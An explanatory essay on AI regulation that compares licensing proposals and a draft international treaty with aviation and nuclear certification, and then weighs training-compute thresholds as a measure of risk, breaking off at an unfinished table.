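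During training, the company tests intermediate versions of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If a version performs much better than predicted, the agency can demand tighter security or stop the run. For example, it might do so if the model matched the world's best models a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly.

Meanwhile the regulator and the developer agree on a **certification basis**, the set of requirements the model must meet, and on a test plan to show that it meets each one, as the FAA and a manufacturer do. Salvador wants AI requirements to be as easy to check as the FAA's. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine airliner to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

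Salvador also keeps the FAA's **special conditions** for novel features. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them. A special condition for the web assistant might require it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

The basis also depends on a **deployment category**, much as the FAA's rules depend on the category of aircraft. A model that only trusted employees use might face fewer requirements about bias than one open to the public. Internal use would still not be a lightly regulated tier overall, because Salvador considers secret internal deployment one of the most serious risks.

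Once the model is trained, the company runs the tests and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If the model fails, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it in a more limited way. The certificate states where and how the company may deploy the model. Inspections, incident reports and new tests continue after release, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

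Salvador expects that it will be very hard to write a complete list of requirements and to find tests that prove compliance with each. Engineers can measure an aircraft's climb gradient directly, but a good score on a test for biased answers doesn't show how a model will behave with millions of users. Salvador acknowledges that very specific requirements can give a false sense of safety, and suggests starting with broader principles while regulators gain experience.

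The case for copying the FAA relies heavily on the safety record of American airlines, much of which comes from the operating rules. But Salvador's process regulates the model itself and largely leaves out the businesses that build products on it.

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model law from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was more graded because it imposed some duties even on developers below the permit level. Salvador leaves models below the threshold to other regulation, but suggests that a later version could have several thresholds, with simple reporting at the lowest.

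### From licences to a treaty

Some authors doubt that any regulator could judge the most powerful models well enough to license them. According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2024), would put all frontier development under a single international body and rely on outright prohibitions instead of graduated duties. Private companies could not gain permission to build frontier models by providing stronger evidence of safety. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than the five tiers.

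Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further by halting frontier development altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has three tiers:

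- Up to 10^22 FLOP, training needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the treaty authorities must approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, new training is illegal.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's upper-tier threshold and a hundredth of the main American one. Even training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, took enough compute to need approval. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers get more capability from the same compute.

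MIRI would prefer to regulate capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and describes its limits as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will be too little to train a superintelligence. It chose low figures because of that uncertainty, and because training methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. The lower threshold is meant to be high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

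To make secret training difficult, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, by MIRI's calculation. At the same rate, however, they would reach 10^22 in about a week:

730 days × (10^22 ÷ 10^24) = 7.3 days

A small group could therefore break the approval rule while obeying the chip rule, so the chip rule helps enforce the upper threshold much more than the lower one. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect clusters of that size.

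The authors acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nonetheless proposed the plan again in May 2026.

### Four models compared

Suppose developers plan four new general-purpose models, each with training compute just over a power of ten. All four can work as agents and match human experts, so they have all three of Aguirre's traits. The table shows what each proposal would require. The entries for Belfield's proposal apply if every suggested step has become law and the threshold is still 10^26.

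| Proposal | Just over 10^24 FLOP | Just over 10^25 FLOP | Just over 10^26 FLOP | Just over 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Licence only if the risk is high enough | Same | Same | Same |
| Belfield | No frontier duties | No frontier duties | Approval before training and before release | Same |
| Aguirre | RT-3: approved plan before training, safety case before deployment | Same, plus compute reports | Same, and too large to avoid strict liability on grounds of size | Prohibited |
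| Salvador | Outside the process, unless the design is novel | Same | Training authorisation and full certification | Same |
| Scher and colleagues | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A model just over 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the treaty but would normally fall outside Salvador's process. Aguirre's ban starts at a thousand times the treaty's compute limit. Aguirre can set the ceiling this high partly because the lower tiers already require strong evidence of safety for any model with all three traits, whatever its size. The treaty has no capability test to identify dangerous models below its ceiling, so it depends more on its compute limit.

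Under Aguirre's approach, a developer must get its plan approved before training an RT-3 model, but it cannot be sure which traits the model will have until after training. Salvador's process partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to predict the model's abilities and letting the regulator stop the run if the predictions prove too low. A regulator could use such predictions to assign a provisional tier and revise it during training.

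### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

The licensing proposals all borrow a central rule from the older industries, that the applicant must show its product is safe, but they have far fewer established standards and tests to support it. An aircraft manufacturer applying for a type certificate can use design standards and test methods that engineers have refined over decades of accidents and near misses. Salvador's proposed agency would have to write many of its requirements while the first applicants waited.

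Aguirre wants AI developers to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure, as the older industries do. The five tiers refer to "authorized levels" of risk without specifying them. The FAA could start from accident rates when it set its failure limits, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. A regulator could still choose a limit on ethical grounds, but would have trouble checking whether a model met it.

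Salvador borrows the most from aviation, but mainly from the FAA's top tiers. The proposal has little that corresponds to Part 23 or the light-sport tier. A developer just below 10^26 FLOP would usually only have to report its compute honestly to the agency, while one just above it would have to go through the whole process.

Belfield draws mainly on nuclear safety cases, but the proposed approvals, unlike the NRC's, have no tiers above the threshold, so the regulator would have to decide case by case how much evidence to require for each training run.

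Scher and colleagues use nuclear power mostly to argue about how much risk a society should tolerate. Governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts attribute to AI, and that would kill far fewer people. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the comparison is a strong argument for precautions, but it gives less support to a fixed ceiling. In aviation, a manufacturer that wants to build a larger airliner than any before it can apply to prove that the design is safe. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows how to prove this for superintelligence, so a regulator would have nothing to examine. The ban in their treaty rests much more on that scientific claim than on any precedent from reactor licensing.

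### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

A common objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies that already dominate AI. An application takes lawyers, engineers and time, which a large company can spare more easily than a start-up. Salvador adds that firms with many products tend to get faster approvals and face a smaller burden of evidence, and that large companies may lobby the regulator for rules that suit them. The NRC's annual fee was a similar burden on small reactors that were subject to it.

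Belfield replies that only five to ten companies can afford frontier training runs, and that compliance would cost little compared with the run itself. Salvador likewise argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts most small firms, and proposes using industry fees to subsidise newcomers. Salvador calls the objection "shallow", meaning that it is not a serious obstacle to licensing.

That rating depends on small companies staying below the threshold. Salvador cites a forecast that the cost of a model with the capabilities associated with 10^26 FLOP would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028. If the cost of compute also falls steeply, a fixed threshold will cover many more companies, including some for which certification costs more than training. Raising the threshold could exempt them, but it might also exempt dangerous models. Salvador considers the falling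 cost a serious problem for the regulator's workload, but it threatens the promised protection of small firms just as seriously.

Anderljung and colleagues take the objection more seriously. They accept that regulation can increase the power of established companies and want its designers to counter this. Besides subsidies, they suggest involving a wide range of groups in rulemaking, using independent experts, rotating officials between posts and making former regulators wait before they join the companies they oversaw. These measures address lobbying better than delay. A start-up with a year's funding might not survive a long review even if the government paid its fees.

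Aguirre answers that uncontrolled development would concentrate power far more than licensing would. A few companies whose systems could replace most human work would have a much greater advantage over everyone else than licensing paperwork could give them. Companies that could not build ever larger models would also put more money into small, specialised ones, which would leave more room for start-ups. Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI and public shares in large AI companies, and does not think that releasing models openly would solve the problem, because users can remove the safeguards.

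A ceiling is harder to reconcile with competition. Under the draft treaty, a company that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement could keep using it, while a newcomer could not legally train a model with more than a hundredth of that compute. The approval rule would also apply to much smaller developers. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around $1 million, so a run at the lower threshold would cost roughly $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and give up useful AI, because they think the alternative could be extinction. A reader who puts that risk much lower has good reason to prefer a licence that newcomers can apply for.

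## Does training compute measure danger as well as seats, weight or reactor power?

Most of the AI laws and licensing proposals start by counting training operations. This makes sense only if the count measures an AI model's danger roughly as well as seats and weight measure an aircraft's and power measures a reactor's.

A good trigger measure passes four tests. It rises and falls with the harm the regulator wants to prevent. The regulator can learn it early, ideally before the dangerous thing exists. It is easy to verify. It is also hard to distort, so a company that lowers it to reach a lighter tier also lowers the danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a similar list for AI and adds that the measure should track the developer's resources. It estimates that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares most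 small firms.

| Measure | Tracks harm | Known early | Cheap to verify | Hard to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Well for people on board, badly for people on the ground | Yes, from the design | Yes, by counting | Mostly: fewer seats means fewer people at risk |
| Weight | Loosely, through the energy of a crash | Roughly in design, exactly once built | Yes, on scales | Partly: makers may leave out safety equipment |
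| Reactor power | Well for decay heat and short-lived fission products | Yes, from the design | Yes, from instruments and records | Mostly: less power means less to release |
| Fuel mass | Loosely: it ignores how hard and how long the fuel has run | Yes, from the design | Yes, from nuclear material accounts | Partly: a small core can run at high power |
| Training compute | Indirectly, through capability | Yes, shortly before training | Fairly, from company and cloud records | Partly: other methods can add capability |

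### Early notice and cheap checks

Training compute works well as an early measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that three to twelve months before training, a developer knows the approximate parameter count but its compute estimate is very uncertain. In the last two weeks before training, the developer has committed the chips and can estimate the total with high confidence. The main run then typically takes two to six months, so a regulator notified at the start has time to prepare, which it would not have if it waited to test the finished model's abilities.

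Verification is harder than counting seats. Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate compute twice, once from the chips and once from the parameters and training data. For 23 models with both figures, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Close to a threshold, they would use the geometric mean. A developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP would report

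√(0.9 × 1.26) × 10^25 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

and land just inside the EU's upper tier.

Two estimates from the same developer won't expose deliberate lying. A regulator could compare the developer's figures with cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, without revealing the model's design. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, Erben and colleagues note, and some developers are part of the same company as their cloud provider.

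### What seats and watts limit

Training compute's serious weakness is that it tracks harm poorly. A 19-seat aeroplane with two pilots carries about 21 people, so no failure can kill more occupants than that.

Reactor power sets a limit of the same sort. Iodine-131, one of the fission products that matter most in an accident, has a half-life of eight days. After a couple of months of steady running, a reactor holds as much as it ever will, because the iodine decays as fast as the reactor makes it. Each watt of heat takes about 3.1 × 10^10 fissions a second, and about 2.9% of fissions lead to iodine-131:

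3.1 × 10^10 × 0.029 ≈ 9 × 10^8 becquerels per watt

A reactor's power limits how much iodine-131 it can build up, and therefore how much it can release, whatever the operators do wrong. If Idaho State's 5-watt reactor ran without a break, it would hold about 4.5 × 10^9 becquerels (decays per second) of iodine-131, roughly what a doctor might give one patient to treat thyroid cancer. A 3,000-megawatt plant holds about 2.7 × 10^18.

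Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so it keeps building up for as long as the fuel stays in the reactor. The mass of fuel limits how much can build up, which power alone doesn't, because each atom of fuel can split only once. That is a physical reason for a fuel limit like the one in the NRC's proposed Part 57.

A reactor's power is a poor predictor of how much of this material will escape in an accident. In 1979 part of the core melted at a Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania that produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat. Its containment building held nearly everything, and about 6 × 10^11 becquerels of iodine-131 got out. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 was only slightly more powerful, at 3,200 megawatts, but it had an unstable design and no comparable containment. It released about 1.8 × 10^18 becquerels, three million times as much. A regulator that looked only at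 power would have put the two reactors in the same tier. Power does still set an upper limit on the release. The formula gives the Chernobyl core about 2.9 × 10^18 becquerels, and even an accident that severe released less than that.

Seat count also misses the danger to people on the ground. In 1992 an El Al cargo Boeing 747 crashed into apartment blocks in Amsterdam, killing the four people on board and 39 on the ground. Judged by seats alone, it would have been classed with light aircraft, but Part 23's separate weight limit excludes planes that heavy.

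None of the measures that set tiers in the design rules accounts for deliberate attacks. The two airliners that hit the World Trade Center in 2001 had 157 people on board, including the hijackers, and killed about 2,600 others. Seat count indicates danger only if nobody crashes the aircraft on purpose, and governments deal with deliberate attacks through security rules. Seat count also limits only the deaths on board in a single crash, while a flaw in one design can cause several crashes. Flawed flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people before regulators grounded the fleet in 2019.

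The older limits therefore apply only to a single machine, mostly to accidents, and in aviation mostly to the people on board. Within that range they hold, and a regulator can work out the worst case from seats, weight or reactor power.

### What training compute leaves open

For AI, no calculation converts 10^26 training operations into a maximum number of deaths, because training compute measures how much arithmetic went into making a model. The harm depends on what the model can do, how widely people copy it and who uses it.

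Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, illustrates the first problem with two models that take the same number of operations to train, only one of which receives safety training afterwards. A compute threshold treats them alike, though the safety-trained model is much less likely to help with something dangerous.

Models differ even more from aircraft because they are easy to copy. A manufacturer has to build each additional aeroplane, and each needs its own airworthiness certificate. Additional copies of a model need storage and chips to run on but no further training. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

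The number of users matters even for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful medical advice once in a million conversations. With 10,000 conversations a day, that happens about once every 100 days. With 100 million a day, it happens 100 times a day, though the training compute is the same. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission that, for this reason, would use the number of users as a sign of systemic risk.

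Compute does set a looser limit. With the methods available at any one time, a general-purpose model trained on very little compute can't do much. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models below 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But this limit comes from observation and moves as training methods improve, whereas the most iodine a 5-watt reactor can hold has not changed since the 1950s.

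### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is linked to risk only through a chain. More compute reduces a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. If all three were simple linear relationships with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be

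0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is an illustration. Nobody has measured the last link, partly because it depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure can still be a good first filter. A regulator with a small staff can't examine every model, but it can use compute to rule out, with little effort, the great majority that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Developers of the remaining models would have to notify the regulator, test their models and assess the risks, and the safeguards required would depend on the results. Heim and Koessler would also allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security during a large training run, provided the developer can drop them if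 they prove unnecessary.

The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way. It begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does. Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the largest models deserve particular scrutiny because their abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability improves smoothly. That may be right, but many dangers are all-or-nothing too,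 such as a cyberattack, which either gets into the system or fails.

### How well compute predicts capability

The filter depends on the link between compute and capability, which Denain measured by comparing models' test scores with estimates of their training compute. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same compute.

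*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), is the most detailed study. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, how much from the field's general progress by the time of release, and how much from the developer's own methods. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

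Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explained 14%, and the release period about 7%. The other 47% came from differences between individual models that none of these factors explained.

Compute looked far more important for the very best models. Mertens and colleagues broke down the score of the top model at each end of the period and attributed 77% of the earlier one's performance to compute and 88% of the later one's. These percentages don't contradict the 32%, which measures how well compute sorts a mixed group of models, most of them small.

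The 88% figure is less secure than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it is for GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found compute to be the main driver at the frontier. Second, compute had a weaker effect among larger models, which are the ones thresholds apply to. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds in the more compute-intensive half of the major developers' models, compared with 1.10 in the other half.

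The wide variation in efficiency is the most troublesome result for setting a compute threshold. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4.1 × 10^26. The EU and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so a model at the bottom of the EU's upper tier could outperform one well inside the American tier. Some of the variation probably reflects specialisation and luck on a single test rather than general ability.

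*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute and fitted a simple formula to the relationship. Hooker had argued a year earlier that nobody was good at predicting specific abilities from scale, and that it was therefore impossible to know where a threshold belonged. The newer work weakens the claim about prediction, but it doesn't establish which benchmark score is dangerous, so Hooker's conclusion about thresholds still stands.

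All of these studies measure exam performance, not harm. They are also weakest on reasoning models, the newest kind, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because they had no data on their inference compute. When they added ten back, compute was still the main driver at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

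### Better data and better methods

Hooker's central objection is that good data and clever training can replace compute. Removing duplicates and poor material from the training data lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years.

Hooker also cites small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But parameters are not compute, and Meta trained its small model on far more text. With the usual rule of thumb and the developers' published figures, the totals are

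Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger model used about five times as much compute, not 22 times. The example still supports Hooker, though less dramatically.

Compute can't be the final measure of risk, because two models with equal compute can differ so much in ability that a regulator can't choose their safeguards from the compute figure. This matters less when compute is used as a filter to find the most advanced models, since the leading developers also use the better methods and generally put the savings into still larger models. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability. A compute filter is much worse at finding every model with a particular dangerous ability, and falling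 training costs make that harder each year.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later training usually added about 1% to the total, so leaving it out simplified the rule and barely changed the total. Erben and colleagues also estimate about 1% for the fine-tuning of Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

Reasoning models changed this. Developers now give a pre-trained model large numbers of problems and reward it for correct solutions, a form of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, and the gains in reasoning were out of proportion to the cost. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and follows the same split:

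9 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model would be below the EU threshold on Heim and Koessler's count and above it on the Commission's, which includes later training.

If compute is used as a filter, then this is mostly a problem of what to count, and the EU's answer is the better one. The problem is still a strong objection to treating compute as a measure of ability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve reasoning much more than one spent on pre-training, and a total counts both equally.

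### Inference compute

Better counting of training can't solve the problem of inference compute, because the extra work takes place after training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check automatically whether each attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

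A user can make an unreliable model reliable without training it further, by using more compute when running it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole strategy of training thresholds, since a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26, and says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

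That goes further than the data support. In the Mertens study, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, even with some reasoning models included, and Ansari's hundredfold saving is a possibility that has not been measured. Extra inference also has limits, since a hundred attempts would be no better than one if the model in the example never found a working attack. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* itself predicts that a model of GPT-4's level could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research.

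A regulator could allow for inference by lowering the threshold. Hooker cites estimates that techniques of this kind are worth between 5 and 20 times as much training compute. To catch every model that could match an unaided 10^26 model, the regulator would have to set the line at

10^26 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

which is half the EU's present figure. To allow for Ansari's hundredfold saving, it would have to go down to 10^24 and examine many more models, most of them harmless.

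This objection weakens the filter more than any other that applies to general-purpose models. A threshold that also counted inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer may not know in advance. The filter still identifies the models that gain most from extra inference, as long as frontier developers combine large training runs with heavy inference. Despite the criticism, Ansari also concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening and are inadequate only on their own.

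### Specialised biology models

A general compute threshold misses some dangerous models. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, normally searches for compounds with low toxicity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that when researchers reversed that goal, the program produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates, including known chemical weapons agents, in under six hours. The protein model AlphaFold needed minimal compute by the standards of frontier language models. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary language models would also exempt systems this small.

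Some governments have responded with lower thresholds for biology. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule from January 2025 that restricts American investment in Chinese AI. It prohibits certain transactions involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. A lower threshold doesn't help much if nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the Biden order's biological threshold by a factor of six without appearing clearly riskier than earlier models.

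For this class of models, the objection rules out compute even as a filter. A regulator would do better to start with the model's purpose and training data, much as the NRC looks at a reactor's fuel instead of its power when the concern is theft. A separate rule for biology would leave the compute filter in place for general-purpose models, where Heim and Koessler propose using it.

### What the errors cost

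Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a compute threshold will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A limit on aircraft seats or reactor power will always have the same problem. How much this matters depends on what happens to the models above and below the threshold.

Requiring a developer to register a harmless model does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on this ground, arguing that some companies will do more paperwork than the regulator intended, but the government will know much more about what developers are building. Rules that stop a company from deploying a model need a careful weighing of harms and benefits, which an operation count can't provide. By that standard, a rough measure like compute is adequate for the publication and reporting duties in the state laws. The draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24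 FLOP needs a much more accurate measure, because it leaves a developer no way to show that a particular model is safe.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the laws differ in how they handle it. The European Commission can place a small but dangerous model in the upper tier on its own initiative. Under the three state laws, a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the frontier rules, even if tests show that it is more dangerous than the models those rules cover.

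## What happens when models are built just under a threshold, or technology moves past it?

Companies often build products just under a threshold when the duties above it are expensive. Technology also keeps changing after lawmakers fix a number, so the same number can later cover very different products. Both problems are older than AI, but the second is much worse for training compute than for aircraft seats or reactor power.

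### Aircraft and reactors built to the limit

The Cessna SkyCourier, a twin-engine turboprop that the FAA certified in 2022, is exactly at both Part 23 limits, with up to 19 passengers and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. The Beechcraft King Air 260, a business turboprop, and the Series 400 Twin Otter both have a maximum take-off weight of 12,500 pounds, the old upper limit for most Part 23 aeroplanes. The FAA still counts anything heavier than that as a "large" aircraft, and its captain needs a rating for that particular type.

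It is hard to tell how much of this clustering comes from the design rules, because other rules use the same numbers. An airline that adds a 20th passenger seat, for example, generally has to add a flight attendant too. A change in 1972 gives clearer evidence. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American airline routes and fares, had exempted commuter carriers from most of its controls if their aeroplanes weighed no more than 12,500 pounds. It replaced that limit with one of 30 passengers, and Short Brothers of Belfast brought out the 30-seat Shorts 330.

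Building an aircraft to the seat limit is mostly harmless, because leaving out the 20th seat also reduces the number of people a crash could kill. Reactor power works much the same way. The University of Missouri's research reactor runs at exactly 10 megawatts, the most the 1958 rule allows, and it holds less radioactive material than a 12-megawatt reactor would.

Fuel mass is easier to work around. The NRC's proposed Part 57 limits fuel to 10 tonnes, and a design that meets this limit and the other entry tests gains a lot. For example, if a plant stays safe without operator action, the company could train and appoint the operators itself, without the NRC examination that Reed's undergraduates take. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that the rule could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

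The limit falls in the gap that the NRC found between large reactors and smaller designs. In *Part 57*, Devanney writes that one of the smaller designs, the upgraded version of NuScale's small water-cooled reactor, "just makes the cut". Devanney is the principal designer of ThorCon, a molten-salt reactor whose standard module produces 557 megawatts of heat, and estimates that a somewhat less powerful version could qualify too. Devanney also believes a good design team could get more than 500 megawatts of electricity from 10 tonnes by using up the fuel faster.

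That would defeat much of the limit's purpose. At 40% efficiency, generating 500 megawatts of electricity takes 1,250 megawatts of heat, five times what a NuScale module produces. The two reactors could hold the same mass of fuel, but the more powerful one would produce about five times as much iodine-131 buildup and decay heat after shutdown. Devanney thinks the obvious single measure of a reactor's worst case is the largest amount of fission products it can hold. The designer could not raise the power without increasing that amount.

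The limit also applies to each reactor separately. A plant with twelve reactors, each holding just under 10 tonnes of fuel, could hold nearly 120 tonnes in total, well within the range for a single large water-cooled reactor. An accident would be unlikely to involve all twelve, though Devanney thinks a serious failure in one reactor could spread to the others. The NRC's proposal requires an applicant to limit the number of reactors on a site and to analyse the hazards they pose to one another.

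The separate 1-rem dose test would still exclude a compact, powerful reactor that released too much radioactive material in its worst assumed accident. But NRC staff members Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026) explain in their briefing *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* that the fuel limit lets the agency screen designs without a severe accident analysis. If a reactor as powerful as the one Devanney describes can meet the fuel limit, the NRC has much less reason to skip that analysis.

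### Models that draw on other models

A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^25 avoids the EU's presumption and gives up very little performance. Going by Denain's results for GPQA Diamond, the model would score about half a percentage point lower. It is hard to know whether anybody has done this on purpose. Epoch AI notes that Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP for Movie Gen, its video generator, but Meta may not have needed more.

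The larger problem is that a model can benefit from compute that doesn't count towards its own total. A developer can modify an existing large model or use it to train a smaller one. The new training may take little compute, even though much of the resulting model's ability comes from the compute used to train the large one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. The one-third cutoff is only an indicator of whether the modification has significantly changed the model's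 generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the cutoff is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model and normally have none of a provider's duties for the result. If it used the same amount to train a new model, the Act would presume that the new model belonged in the upper tier.

The rule would also miss some modifications that matter. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on the later training that made it a reasoning model, which is 25% (20 ÷ 80) of the compute used to train the original model. If a different company had done this later training, it would have stayed below the rule's one-third threshold.

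A high cutoff spares the many businesses that adapt a model with a tiny fraction of its original compute, and the original provider keeps its own duties. But counting operations is a poor way to tell whether a model has changed significantly. Another study in the Commission's research collection proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, which is closer to what the guidelines are meant to identify but takes more testing.

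California's SB 53 adds the compute for the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, with no one-third rule. A developer that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the 10^26 threshold.

However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. If one company did the pre-training and an unrelated company did the rest, neither would appear to qualify, though the finished model would be the same. In the EU, the second company would have used 37.5% as much compute as the first, enough to make it a provider.

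When a smaller model learns from a larger one, neither the EU nor California counts the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues would add only the compute the larger model uses while helping to train the smaller one. When a developer merges several models, Erben and colleagues would count any shared training compute once and add the training compute unique to each model.

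Erben and colleagues also recommend counting safety training in the total, because methods that make a model safer often make it more capable. They expect any definition to encourage designs that meet its wording but not its purpose, and they think regulators will have to keep revising it.

### When the same ability takes less compute

Even if every developer reported honestly and nobody tried to stay under a threshold, better training methods would gradually undermine it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes, after three years,

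10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Threefold a year is close to a widely used estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data on 231 language models Erben and colleagues reproduce, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If an ability first took 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for it three years later would differ greatly between the two ends of that interval.

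| Rate of improvement | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
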